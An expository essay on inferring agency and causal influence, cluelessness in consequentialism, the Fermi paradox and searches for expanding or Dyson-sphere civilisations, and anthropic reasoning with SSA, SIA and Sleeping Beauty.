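*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system is an agent only relative to a frame, meaning a set of choices about how to describe it. One choice is where to draw the system's boundary, such as whether the stick a person uses to feel her way is part of the agent. Other choices settle which variables count as possible sources of the system's actions, which goals count as meaningful, and which changes in its behaviour count as adapting. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing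 Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2026) rejects this view because it would make agency a property of the observer's perspective. It also argues that behaviour alone can mislead, and proposes examining the system's internal processing. A system can be an agent, it argues, only if its own activity changes the rules by which it transforms its inputs. A thermostat fails this condition, and a system that meets it may still not be an agent.

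Dependence on a frame is only a limited problem for someone deciding how to act. She chooses the variables based on what she can do and what she cares about, and once she has chosen them, whether the thing in front of her adapts is a matter of fact. Looking inside it would give her useful further evidence, but she can rarely do that with a stranger and never with a distant civilisation.

### Measuring influence in bits

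An experimenter may also want to know how strongly one agent influences another. Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani proposed a measure called information flow, which *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) describes as the information that two variables share when chance sets the source. If Ann's act a comes up with probability p(a), and p(b) is the resulting overall probability of Ben's response b, then

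flow from Ann to Ben = Σ p(a) × p(b | do(a)) × log₂ [p(b | do(a)) / p(b)]

where the sum runs over every combination of act and response.

Suppose a fair coin tells Ann to say 0 or 1, and Ben writes down what he hears, correctly 90% of the time. Overall he writes each digit half the time. For each of Ann's digits, the right response has probability 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1, so the flow is

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.763 − 0.232 ≈ 0.53 bits

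A perfect listener would give 1 bit, and one who ignored Ann would give 0. An accuracy of 75%, halfway between guessing and perfect accuracy, gives only 0.19 bits. A listener who wrote the wrong digit 90% of the time would also give 0.53 bits, because Ann's choice would affect his response just as much.

The result depends on the coin. If an observer only records the moves of twins who cooperate half the time and match each other in 90% of games, the moves also share 0.53 bits of information. If a coin sets one twin's move, the other twin's move matches it no more often than chance, and the flow is zero.

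Each direction of influence needs its own experiment, since Ann may influence Ben even if he doesn't influence her. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) develops a related measure of incoming influence, based on how far an agent's observations affect what it does. None of these numbers measures how much the influence matters, because one bit could decide what someone eats for lunch or whether a missile is launched.

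The flow also depends on how often the coin picks each act. If Ann says 1 only 1% of the time, the flow to the same listener falls to about 0.025 bits, although he responds to each digit as before. A low figure can therefore mean either that Ben is unresponsive or that Ann rarely varies what she does.

### How a thermostat hides its influence

A good thermostat keeps a room at the same temperature whatever the weather. Someone who recorded the heating and the temperature would see the heating vary while the temperature stayed constant, and might conclude that the heating does not affect the temperature.

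In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2015) simulated a simple controller of this kind. Its output O changes at the rate k(R − P), where P is the quantity it senses, R is the target and k is 100. P is the sum of O and the outside influences D. In a heated room, O is the heat supplied, P is the temperature, R is the desired temperature and D is the weather.

| Pair | Direct causal link | Correlation |
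|---|---|---|
| Heating and temperature | Yes, both ways | 0.002 |
| Weather and temperature | Yes | 0.043 |
| Weather and heating | No, only through the temperature | −0.999 |

Correlations below about 0.05 were indistinguishable from zero in these simulations. The pattern of correlations is therefore almost the reverse of the pattern of causal connections, and more data would not correct it. Many methods for inferring causes from observation assume that influence produces some correlation, but a controller works by removing that correlation.

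Experiments can mislead here too. A candle placed near the thermostat seems to cool the rest of the room, because the heating turns down. An experimenter who tries to set the temperature must either overpower the heating, which puts the heating in a state it would never normally reach, or add a disturbance that the thermostat cancels. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) raises a similar doubt about measuring information flow by disturbing a system, since the result may not describe the system when left alone.

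The same cancelling can reveal a controller. Kennaway describes a test in which the experimenter pushes on something that ought to move and finds it barely does. If Ann keeps taking coins from a jar and the level never falls, somebody or something is refilling it. She can then look for whatever changes in step with her withdrawals.

This test finds controllers, and a controller need not be an agent. To check whether it is one, the experimenter could replace the heater with a cooler that the same controls operate. The thermostat would respond to a cold room by cooling it further, whereas a person at the controls would soon notice and do the opposite. By the definition in *Discovering Agents*, the thermostat is an agent only when considered together with its designers, who would have built it differently for a room with a cooler. Kenton and colleagues think that simple systems often owe their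 apparent goals to the process that created them, so an experimenter who finds a thermostat has good reason to look for its designers too.

### Agents that respond only to rare acts

Suppose a hidden agent responds to only one of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 binary signals. Another agent trying sequences at random would need about three million attempts for a 95% chance of hitting the right one. If every sequence is equally likely, the information flow to the hidden agent is about 0.00002 bits, even though it always responds to the right sequence.

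If 1,000 randomly chosen acts produce no response, the experimenter can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of such acts would produce one. This is only weak evidence that no other agent is there, because an agent may have good reason to ignore nearly everything.

The procedure in *Discovering Agents* would find the hidden agent in principle, because it tries every setting of every variable. With 20 two-valued variables, however, there are 262,144 ways to fix the other 18 while testing a single pair. The guarantee also covers only acts the experimenter thought to include. A more practical approach is to guess what the agent might care about and test that, although an agent that wants to stay hidden can withhold its response until the test ends.

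### When the experimenter is part of the experiment

The experimenters so far have set variables from outside the system they study. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) makes this requirement explicit by assuming that nothing in the system can change the intervening agent's behaviour. A person who wants to know what her own choices would do can't meet this requirement, because her choices come from a brain that is part of the world, and the people she is asking about may have helped to shape it.

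Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant examined this problem in *Embedded Agency* (2019). They contrast someone playing a video game, who is separate from the world on the screen, with an agent that is made of the same stuff as its surroundings and has to reason about itself as part of them. Such an agent can have trouble even choosing between a $5 note and a $10 note.

Suppose the agent is a program that knows its own code. It searches for proofs about what each choice would bring, and takes the note with the higher proven payoff. If it proved the statement "if I take the 5, I get $5, and if I take the 10, I get nothing", it would take the 5. The part about the 10 would then be true, because logicians count an if-statement as true whenever its "if" part is false. So if the statement were provable, it would be true, and the agent can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, the statement is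 therefore provable. An agent that finds this proof first will take the $5.

A related difficulty applies to people, even though they don't reason by formal proof. If Ann is certain that she will never insult her employer, then P(S | she insults him) is undefined, because calculating it means dividing by zero. A follower of evidential decision theory needs that number to compare her options. A follower of causal decision theory can instead imagine an intervention on her own choice, but she then has to decide what the intervention would leave unchanged, and she can't run the experiment to check.

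Ann can still let a coin decide for her, as in a drug trial. This works well for small choices that she can repeat, such as whether to greet a neighbour. But it measures the influence of acts chosen by coin, which may differ from that of acts she chooses herself. If Ben knows about the coin, he may be less grateful for a present than he would be if Ann had meant it. The coin also breaks any correlation between Ann's choice and that of someone who thinks like her, so a follower of EDT can't use the experiment to find out whether that correlation exists. And people have good reason not to leave a very important, one-time choice to chance.

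### Influence that nobody can foresee

Experiments rely on repetition, but most of an act's effects never repeat. Suppose Ann helps a stranger across the road, and a driver who waits for them gets home half a minute late. If he and his wife conceive a child that night, a different sperm will probably fertilize the egg, and a different person will be born. If that person and each descendant have two children, the tenth generation will include about a thousand people who would not otherwise have existed, all of whom will also delay other drivers. Given enough time, an ordinary act may change something almost everywhere in its future light cone that people or their signals reach.

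The philosopher James Lenman used this point against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), he imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, one of whose distant descendants is Hitler. Lenman argued that effects on who is born spread and grow, rather than dying away like ripples on a pond, as some consequentialists had hoped the effects of an act would. The foreseeable consequences are then a tiny part of the total, so a person trying to choose the act with the best consequences has almost no idea which one it is.

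A natural reply is that the unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation. Helping the stranger might lead to a tyrant's birth, but so might walking past. Suppose the foreseeable benefit of helping is 1 unit, and the unforeseeable effects are either a gain or a loss of a million units, with the gain having probability p. The expected benefit is

1 + (2p − 1) × 1,000,000

This equals 1 if p is exactly one half, so she should help, but it equals −1 if p is 0.499999, so she should walk past. Lenman doubted that anyone is entitled to assume exactly one half, because having no reason to favour either result is different from having a reason to think them equally likely.

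Hilary Greaves answered him in *Cluelessness* (2016) by separating two kinds of case. In the case of the stranger at the road, she finds it hard to deny that the unforeseeable effects balance out. For any story in which helping leads to a tyrant, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. Ann has no evidence favouring either story, so she can decide by the foreseeable benefit. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it harmless.

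Greaves is more worried by what she calls complex cluelessness, in which there are real but conflicting reasons to expect particular long-term effects. Buying bed nets to prevent malaria, for example, saves children's lives. This may enlarge the future population, or it may lead parents to have fewer children, and a larger population might be good or bad for later generations. These reasons aren't symmetric, so nothing justifies setting p at one half. She suggests that the evidence may not support any single value of p. The expected benefit could then be positive for some reasonable values and negative for others, and more research on malaria would be unlikely to settle whether it is positive.

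Both cases depend on the difference between influence that exists and influence that an agent can foresee. On the interventionist definition, Ann influences the person born because the driver was late, since that person would not have existed if she had walked past. But nothing she knows makes any particular future person more likely if she helps than if she doesn't. The information flow from her act to that person's life is zero when calculated from her own probabilities. The general's lieutenant was in the same position, because changing his bit always reversed the message but left its probabilities unchanged.

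Under causal decision theory, Ann weighs acts by the probabilities of their effects, so an influence she cannot foresee in any direction gives her no reason to choose one act over another. She may be causally connected to nearly everyone who will ever live within reach of Earth, but she can deliberately help or harm someone only if she can estimate how her act would affect them.

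## What the absence of visible civilisations shows

Astronomers can look for signs of civilisations in other galaxies, but they cannot run experiments on them. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light-years away, so a message and its reply would take about five million years. So far, astronomers have found no signs of distant civilisations. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" Our galaxy has so many stars that it seemed likely to contain other civilisations, some of which should have been visible. The conflict between this expectation and the lack of visible civilisations is called the Fermi paradox.

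How far an empty sky should change anyone's mind depends on how visible the civilisations would be. Let p be the probability, before anyone looks, that a certain region contains a civilisation, and let d be the chance that we would have noticed it by now if it did. By Bayes' rule, the probability after no sighting is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If a civilisation has a 50% probability of existing, and we would have a 90% chance of having seen it if it did, then not seeing it lowers the probability to 9%. If the chance of having seen it is only 1%, the probability falls only to 49.7%. That chance depends heavily on what the civilisation does. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) cites an estimate that astronomers could detect radio emissions like ours from at most about 60 light-years away. A civilisation that used most of the starlight in its galaxy would be visible from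 other galaxies.

### Why multiplying best guesses misleads

The usual starting point for p is the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to get N, the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. The next three factors are the fraction of habitable planets that develop life, the fraction of those that develop intelligence, and the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable. L is the number of years a detectable civilisation lasts. Published values of N range from 0.0003 to 100 million.

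Sandberg and colleagues blame the paradox on using a single best guess for each factor. In their toy example, nine unknown factors multiply to give the chance that a star has a civilisation, and each factor is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, which gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance that it had none would be about 4 × 10^(−44). Drawing each factor at random from its range instead gives an empty galaxy about 21% of the time.

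Both calculations give an average of 100 civilisations. In the second, a minority of draws with very high numbers keeps the average up, while half of the draws give an expected number below about nine. Using only best guesses hides this spread because it treats every factor as known.

The real factors are much less certain than those in the toy example. Sandberg and colleagues let L range from 100 years to 10 billion, but the most uncertain factor is how often life begins. Nobody knows what chemical steps it requires or how much suitable material a young planet offers. They centred their estimate on one origin of life per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The resulting average for N is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. They put the probability that we are alone at 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe. When they instead recombined other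 researchers' published guesses at random, they got 30% and 10%.

They then applied Bayes' rule to several kinds of silence.

| Evidence | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation found at 1,000 randomly chosen stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 60 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide engineering in about 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
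| No permanent settlement has ever spread to our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Hearing nothing from nearby stars barely changes the estimates, because listening would miss most civilisations even if the galaxy had many. The lack of settlement changes them a great deal, but only if we assume that some civilisations spread between stars and that we would recognise the result. For the row on galaxy-wide engineering, we assume a 50% chance that such engineering is possible and a 1% chance that any given civilisation achieves it. If astronomers are systematically unable to recognise civilisations, the right answer is between the first row and the row in question.

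The absence of visible civilisations also affects the estimates of the seven factors by different amounts. Taking it into account reduced the median estimate for the fraction of planets with life by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, but reduced the median lifetime of a civilisation by at most about half. The absence is therefore much stronger evidence that life rarely begins than that civilisations soon die out.

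*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) objects that such estimates should take account of humanity's own existence. The 38% comes from cases in which N is below 10^(−10), which is too low to expect even one civilisation in the observable universe. The paper argues that these cases deserve less weight because at least one civilisation exists, although we may still be alone in the galaxy. It acknowledges that statisticians and philosophers disagree about whether people may use their own existence as evidence in this way.

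### Civilisations that expand

Some civilisations might make themselves much easier to see by spreading across many galaxies. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby" civilisations, which expand in every direction at the same speed, visibly change the space they occupy, and prevent species like ours from arising there.

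Their argument starts from how early humans seem to have appeared. Suppose evolution must pass through n hard steps, each of which would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance that a planet completes them all within a time T is then proportional to Tⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that has twice as long has 64 times the chance. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, some by a factor of 2,000, so most advanced life should appear long after today unless planets around long-lived stars are nearly all uninhabitable. Grabby civilisations would explain why we are so early, because if they will soon fill the universe, any species that arises in unoccupied space must do so before then.

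The first of the model's three parameters is the power n. On average, n hard steps divide a planet's habitable period into n + 1 equal parts, the last of which is the time left after the final step. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years. Life appeared after about 0.4 billion years, which suggests 12.5 hard steps. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which suggests 3.9. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as their middle value and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible.

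The second parameter sets how often grabby civilisations arise. Hanson and colleagues estimate it by treating today's date as a random draw from the dates on which such civilisations begin. The third is how fast they expand. On average, grabby civilisations hold a third to a half of the universe by the time a new one begins. If they spread slowly, we should see occupied regions in the sky, most looking larger than the full Moon. We see none, so Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light.

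With these values, grabby civilisations would arise about once per million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. In simulations with six hard steps and expansion at half the speed of light, the middle half of the waits falls between 0.5 and 2.2 billion years. These are the times until two expanding frontiers meet, and the wait would be at least twice as long if humanity stayed at home.

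### How much warning an expanding civilisation gives

Suppose a civilisation starts to expand from a place a distance D away, at speed v. Ignoring the expansion of space, its first light reaches us after a time D/c and its frontier after D/v, so the warning time is

D/v − D/c

For a civilisation that starts a billion light-years away, this gives

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Warning time | Distance of the frontier when its first light arrives |
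|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 billion years | 900 million light-years |
| 50% | 1 billion years | 500 million light-years |
| 90% | 110 million years | 100 million light-years |
| 99% | 10 million years | 10 million light-years |

A fast expander is therefore visible only briefly before it arrives. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, calculate that the number we should expect to see is proportional to 1 − v³, where v is the expansion speed as a fraction of light speed. The light from an expansion has filled a sphere, and the civilisation has filled a smaller one with v times the radius and v³ times the volume. We can see the civilisation coming only if we are inside the larger sphere and outside the smaller one. Of all the expanders whose first light has reached us, 87.5% would still be on their way if they travelled at half the speed of light, but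 only 3% if they travelled at 99% of it.

Now suppose that there are three such expanders on average, and that none has reached the Earth. The chance that we would see none of them is about 7% if they expand at half the speed of light and about 91% if they expand at 99% of it. Seeing none is therefore strong evidence against the slower expanders but hardly any evidence against the faster ones.

This comparison assumes that nobody has reached Earth. Fast expanders probably would have done so by now, and if we count their absence as evidence too, the difference disappears, because the chance that Earth is unreached and the sky is empty is 5% at either speed. But if someone had taken over the Solar System long ago, humans would probably never have evolved. So whether Earth's being unreached counts as evidence depends on whether one reasons anthropically by SSA or SIA, as Kipping (2026) discusses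 in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*.

The absence of visible civilisations is weakest as evidence about the fastest expanders, which are also the most likely to become connected to us. A civilisation has to arrive to have much physical effect here, and one that sets out today at 99% of light speed can reach us from nearly eight times as many galaxies as one travelling at half the speed of light.

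### Is humanity's date a random draw?

The estimated meeting time depends on treating humanity's date as typical of the dates on which grabby civilisations begin. Hanson and colleagues argue that this is reasonable even if our descendants never expand, just as a person on a strange planet can estimate its gravity from how high she thinks she could jump, without jumping. Their argument does require that humanity has some chance of becoming grabby within about ten million years, and that our place and time are not unusual for such a beginning.

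A critic can question the choice of this group for the draw. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) cautions that different reference classes can lead to substantially different conclusions about life elsewhere. Most observers who ever live may belong to civilisations that have spread across thousands of galaxies. If so, a random draw from all observers would almost never pick a young species on a single planet, and our date would tell us little about when such civilisations begin. Even if this group is the right one, somebody has to be unusually early, so a single draw could mislead us.

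Kipping notes that other researchers have forcefully challenged the hard steps as well, and he offers a simpler model without them. In this model, each galaxy has a small, constant chance of launching a wave of expansion, such as a wave of self-copying probes, and no new observers arise where a wave has passed. If waves could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and travelled at a tenth of the speed of light, they would have filled half the universe by now if one galaxy in a million had launched one. Close to the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. Ten times as many launches would have left 0.1% of the universe free.

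Either such launches are extremely rare, then, or we live in one of the remaining gaps. The difference matters to an agent who wants to know whom she will be connected to, because if launches are that rare, the nearest expander may be forever out of reach. Kipping's model doesn't settle which is true, so without the random draw it gives no date for a meeting.

### Quiet and hiding civilisations

Expansion might not be visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread without making whole galaxies glow with heat, so searches for such galaxies do not rule out this kind of expansion. Hanson and colleagues allow for a version of their model in which occupied space looks only slightly different and astronomers have missed it. Astronomers could not then infer the speed of expansion from the apparently empty sky, and slow expanders would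 be possible again. The borders of the occupied regions would form long circular arcs across the sky, which astronomers could look for.

Other civilisations may be hiding. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, suggests that intelligent species might keep quiet because they worry about who is listening. He also considers the possibility that something tends to wipe out species that advertise themselves, leaving only the discreet ones. For a hidden civilisation, d is close to zero, so silence barely changes the probability that it exists.

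The usual objection is that hiding explains the silence only if nearly every civilisation hides. Sandberg and colleagues point out that if 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves, the remaining 1% would still pose the paradox, and the same applies to hiding. Some astronomers call the assumption that every civilisation will make the same choice a "monocultural fallacy". This is a good objection to hiding as a free choice, but it is weaker against Kent's other suggestion, that conspicuous species die out, because the survivors would then be quiet whatever most species preferred. However, whatever destroys the conspicuous species would have to work over great distances and remain unseen.

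Hanson and colleagues also argue that quiet civilisations, which never expand, must be rare if grabby ones develop from them. For even one other quiet civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy, there would have to be more than 10,000 of them for each one that becomes grabby. For one to be active here now, assuming each lasts a million years, the ratio would have to exceed ten million. Someone who thinks humanity has a fair chance of spreading between galaxies should therefore not expect neighbours close enough to talk to. These ratios depend on the model's estimate of how often grabby civilisations arise, and therefore on its assumption of a random draw.

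### Searches for large-scale engineering

The most developed searches look for waste heat. A civilisation could surround a star with a swarm of solar collectors, which astronomers call a Dyson sphere. Nearly all the energy they collected would end up as heat, however the civilisation used it, so the swarm would glow in the infrared. Warm dust also glows in the infrared, so an infrared excess alone is weak evidence of a civilisation.

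In *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (January 2026), Huang, Tao and Zhang reported limits from 19,617 galaxies. They treated all of each galaxy's mid-infrared light as possible waste heat, which gives an upper limit on what a civilisation there could be producing. They concluded with 95% confidence that at most 0.016% of nearby galaxies turn 21% or more of a Milky Way's starlight into heat at around room temperature. That percentage follows from the sample size, because if a fraction f of galaxies had such engineering, the chance of finding none among K galaxies would be about e^(−fK), which falls to 5% when f is 3/K.

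Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, criticise this approach because it can set an upper limit on waste heat but can never detect any. It also excluded galaxies that are unusually bright in the infrared, where a real civilisation might be, although Huang and colleagues got nearly the same limits when they included those galaxies. Curtis and colleagues modelled the stars, dust and central black hole of each of 129 galaxies and checked whether adding a swarm to the model improved the fit. By adding artificial signals to the data, they found that they could detect swarms capturing as little as 4–5% of the starlight in galaxies with little star formation. None of the 129 galaxies showed signs of a swarm. They concluded that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have swarms that capture a quarter of the starlight.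 Their test of each galaxy was far better than the January one, but their limit is much looser because the sample is much smaller.

Curtis and colleagues also review earlier searches. One, of about 100,000 infrared sources, could rule out only civilisations that used at least 50–80% of their galaxy's starlight. Another covered about three million galaxies and found none wrapped in a cold, opaque screen, but it could not have detected a partial screen.

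Project Hephaistos examined about five million stars in the Milky Way, all within 1,000 light-years, and in 2024 reported seven possible Dyson spheres, all small red stars with more infrared light than expected. Astronomers soon found radio sources close to three of them. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (2025) raises the possibility that distant, dusty galaxies lie behind all seven. According to *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026), one estimate suggests that such galaxies are common enough to account for every candidate by chance. The project has since observed two of the candidates with the James Webb Space Telescope (*Project Hephaistos*, 2026). Curtis and colleagues consider it established that Dyson spheres are rare in our galaxy.

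Searching nearby galaxies is a poor way to detect civilisations that expand quickly. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) points out that if grabby civilisations exist, we should look for them far away, since we must live in a region that none of them has reached. The typical galaxy in the January survey is about 280 million light-years from here. A civilisation that set out from that distance at half the speed of light would be visible for 280 million years before it arrived, but one travelling at 99% of the speed of light would be visible for less than three million. Curtis and colleagues hope to extend their method to about ten million galaxies. That would greatly improve the odds of detecting a slow expander, or a civilisation that stayed in its own galaxy, but a fast expander would still be visible only briefly before it got here.

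## What an agent can infer from its own existence

An agent's own existence is one piece of evidence about how common observers are, even if it has never seen another civilisation. Philosophers disagree about how strong this evidence is. On one view it makes a universe full of observers almost certain, and on another it shows very little. They usually introduce the disagreement with a puzzle called the Sleeping Beauty problem.

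### Sleeping Beauty

On Sunday, researchers put a woman called Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows the plan, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

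David Lewis argued that Beauty should assign heads a probability of one half when she wakes, because she knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once however the coin landed, so waking gives her no new evidence about the toss. The rival answer is one third, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, only about a third of her wakings would follow heads.

Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, argued that Beauty should give heads a probability of one third by comparing the three situations she might be in. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour either day, since the two wakings feel the same and belong to the same world. Monday with tails and Tuesday with tails are therefore equally likely. The researchers wake her on Monday whichever way the coin lands, so they could toss it on Monday night.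 If she then learned that it was Monday, she should give heads a probability of one half, because the coin is fair and would not yet have been tossed. Monday with heads is therefore as likely as Monday with tails, so each of the three situations has a probability of one third.

Someone who answers one half gives Monday after heads a probability of 1/2 and the other two situations 1/4 each. On learning that it is Monday, she must raise her probability for heads to (1/2)/(3/4), or two-thirds, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. Answering one third is odd too, because Beauty is sure on Sunday that she will be less confident in heads on Monday, although she will learn nothing in between that rules out any way the world might be. Elga accepted this and explained that Beauty's position in time becomes relevant to how the coin landed only when she wakes.

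Recent papers disagree about whether Beauty learns anything when she wakes. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to argue that her confidence in heads should stay at one half, because she is certain to wake after either result and so waking can't favour tails. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) argues for one third, because after heads she would sleep through one of the two days, so being awake gives her information. The first argument treats her evidence as "I wake at some point", and the second treats it as "I am awake now". *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) notes that some people consider the problem ill-posed. If Beauty always guesses tails, she is right in half of the experiments but at two-thirds of her wakings, and the puzzle doesn't specify which her confidence should match.

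### Two rules for counting observers

The two answers correspond to two general rules that *Anthropic Bias* (Bostrom 2002) made central to the subject. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an observer reasons as if she were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in her reference class, the set of observers among whom she counts herself. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she favours each hypothesis in proportion to how many observers with her evidence would exist if it were true.

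For a hypothesis H, let n(H) be the number of observers who would have exactly her evidence if H were true, and let N(H) be the number in her reference class. The rules are then

SSA: P(H | her evidence) ∝ P(H) × n(H) / N(H)

SIA: P(H | her evidence) ∝ P(H) × n(H)

where ∝ means that she still has to scale the results so that they add up to 1. If we count each of Beauty's wakings as an observer, heads has one and tails has two, all with the same evidence. SSA multiplies heads by 1/1 and tails by 2/2, which leaves heads at one half. SIA multiplies heads by 1 and tails by 2, which gives one third.

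Bostrom defined SIA slightly differently, as a boost to each hypothesis H in proportion to N(H), the total number of observers, which one then combines with SSA. SSA contributes a factor of n(H)/N(H), so the product is n(H), the same result. Because N(H) cancels, SIA doesn't depend on the choice of reference class, as long as the class includes everyone with the observer's evidence.

### A thousand civilisations out of reach

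Suppose Ann gives equal probability to two hypotheses about the universe. Under the first, Few, it contains only her own civilisation. Under the second, Many, it contains 1,001 civilisations, each with a counterpart of Ann who has exactly her evidence. These civilisations are all more than 16.5 billion light-years apart, so no signal sent now will ever pass between them. For simplicity, we count each civilisation as one observer.

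Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), Ann should multiply the probability of Few by 1 and that of Many by 1,001, then renormalise. Her even odds become 1,001 to 1 in favour of Many, which gives Many a probability of 99.9%. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the odds stay even if she counts only observers with her evidence.

Whether Few or Many is true, she can affect only her own civilisation, and under Many this holds whichever of the 1,001 civilisations she lives in. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) who judges an act by whom it helps or harms will therefore make the same choice whether she gives Many a probability of 50% or 99.9%.

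This result depends on where the civilisations are. If a thousand of them were close together and only one was isolated, Ann would have a 1,000 in 1,001 chance, given Many, of living in the cluster, with 999 neighbours she could influence. Her existence is evidence about how many observers there are, but she can use it to infer whom she is connected to only if she has a theory of where those observers are. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, also separates whether other civilisations exist from which regions they can reach. He says SIA raises the probability of other civilisations, and adds that if intelligent life is sparse, some regions may be physically inaccessible to all advanced civilisations.

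### A thousand civilisations within reach

Now suppose that under Many all 1,001 civilisations lie within a sphere 8.25 billion light-years in radius, so that any two can influence each other. SIA still favours Many by 1,001 to 1, but now Ann should be almost certain under SIA that she can influence a thousand other civilisations. If she broadcasts a warning, she should expect it to reach about 999 civilisations under SIA and 500 under the version of SSA that left the odds even. When the extra thousand were out of reach, the expected number was zero under both rules.

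Neighbours within reach may also be visible. Ann has seen none, so n(Many) counts only the civilisations that have also seen nobody. If each had a 90% chance of noticing a neighbour by now, about 100 of the 1,001 would share her evidence, and SIA would favour Many by only 100 to 1. If the chance were 99.9%, the odds would be roughly even. An empty sky is not evidence against a thousand civilisations that nobody here could ever have seen.

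Kipping raises this conflict for the real universe. SIA leads us to expect a universe crowded with observers, but astronomers have found none besides us, although they have searched only a small part of the possibilities. He suggests that a supporter of SIA needs something that suppresses observers, and he considers this tacit support for his model, in which waves of expansion prevent new observers from arising. This support is weaker if other observers exist but are quiet.

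### Choosing a reference class

SSA left Ann's odds even because she counted only observers with her evidence. Suppose both hypotheses also include civilisations whose members have different evidence, perhaps because they live under a red sun. If she includes these observers in her reference class, the odds change.

| Other civilisations in the class | Odds for Many under SSA | Odds for Many under SIA |
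|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 1,001 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 501 to 1 | 1,001 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 to 1 | 1,001 to 1 |

If the class includes a thousand others, for example, the share of it that has Ann's evidence is 1/1,001 on Few and 1,001/2,001 on Many. As the class grows, SSA's answers approach those of SIA. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) calls this effect puzzling because the boundary of the class can seem arbitrary. SSA doesn't specify whether the class includes people under red suns, animals or machines.

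*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* argues that the choice of reference class is harmless if the class is at least as large as the group one is asking about. In its main example, Alice was raised in a cell and knows that she was born in Wales, but has never learned the population of Wales or the United States. If she starts by treating every split of their combined population as equally likely, her birthplace should raise the probability that Wales has more people from 1/2 to 3/4. If she widened the class to include the rest of Britain and North America, her evidence would also bear on the two countries' share of that wider population. It would still favour a large Welsh share of the two countries' combined population, just as before.

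This works when her opinions about the different shares are independent; otherwise, the paper's formula contains an extra term. Few and Many fix the numbers in advance, so the shares are not independent, and widening the class from a thousand others to a million still doubles the odds.

Researchers in astronomy use humanity's circumstances to infer where other observers are. *Solar Hegemony* (2025) starts from the age of the universe and the type of star we orbit. Small red stars outnumber and outlast stars like the Sun, so our orbiting a Sun-like star this early suggests that red stars rarely produce observers like us. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* accepts a mild version of this inference, but points out that it treats us as a random draw from individuals, not from civilisations. Sun-like stars may therefore have larger populations rather than more civilisations. Most observers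 around red stars may also live in the distant future, which our early date doesn't rule out unless life follows a similar timetable around both kinds of star.

### The presumptuous philosopher

The best-known objection to SIA is a thought experiment by Bostrom. Physicists have narrowed the candidates for a final theory to two. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion trillion trillion. The physics favours neither, but a simple experiment would decide between them. A philosopher tells the physicists that the experiment is unnecessary, because SIA already makes the theory with more observers a trillion times more likely. If they ran it anyway and the result favoured the smaller universe by a million to one, she would still consider the larger one a million times more likely.

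Her argument assumes that the two theories start out equally likely, that SIA is correct, and that the second theory implies a trillion times as many observers with her evidence. Armstrong points out that the last assumption can fail. If there were exactly one such philosopher under either theory, the extra observers would not share her evidence and the odds would stay even.

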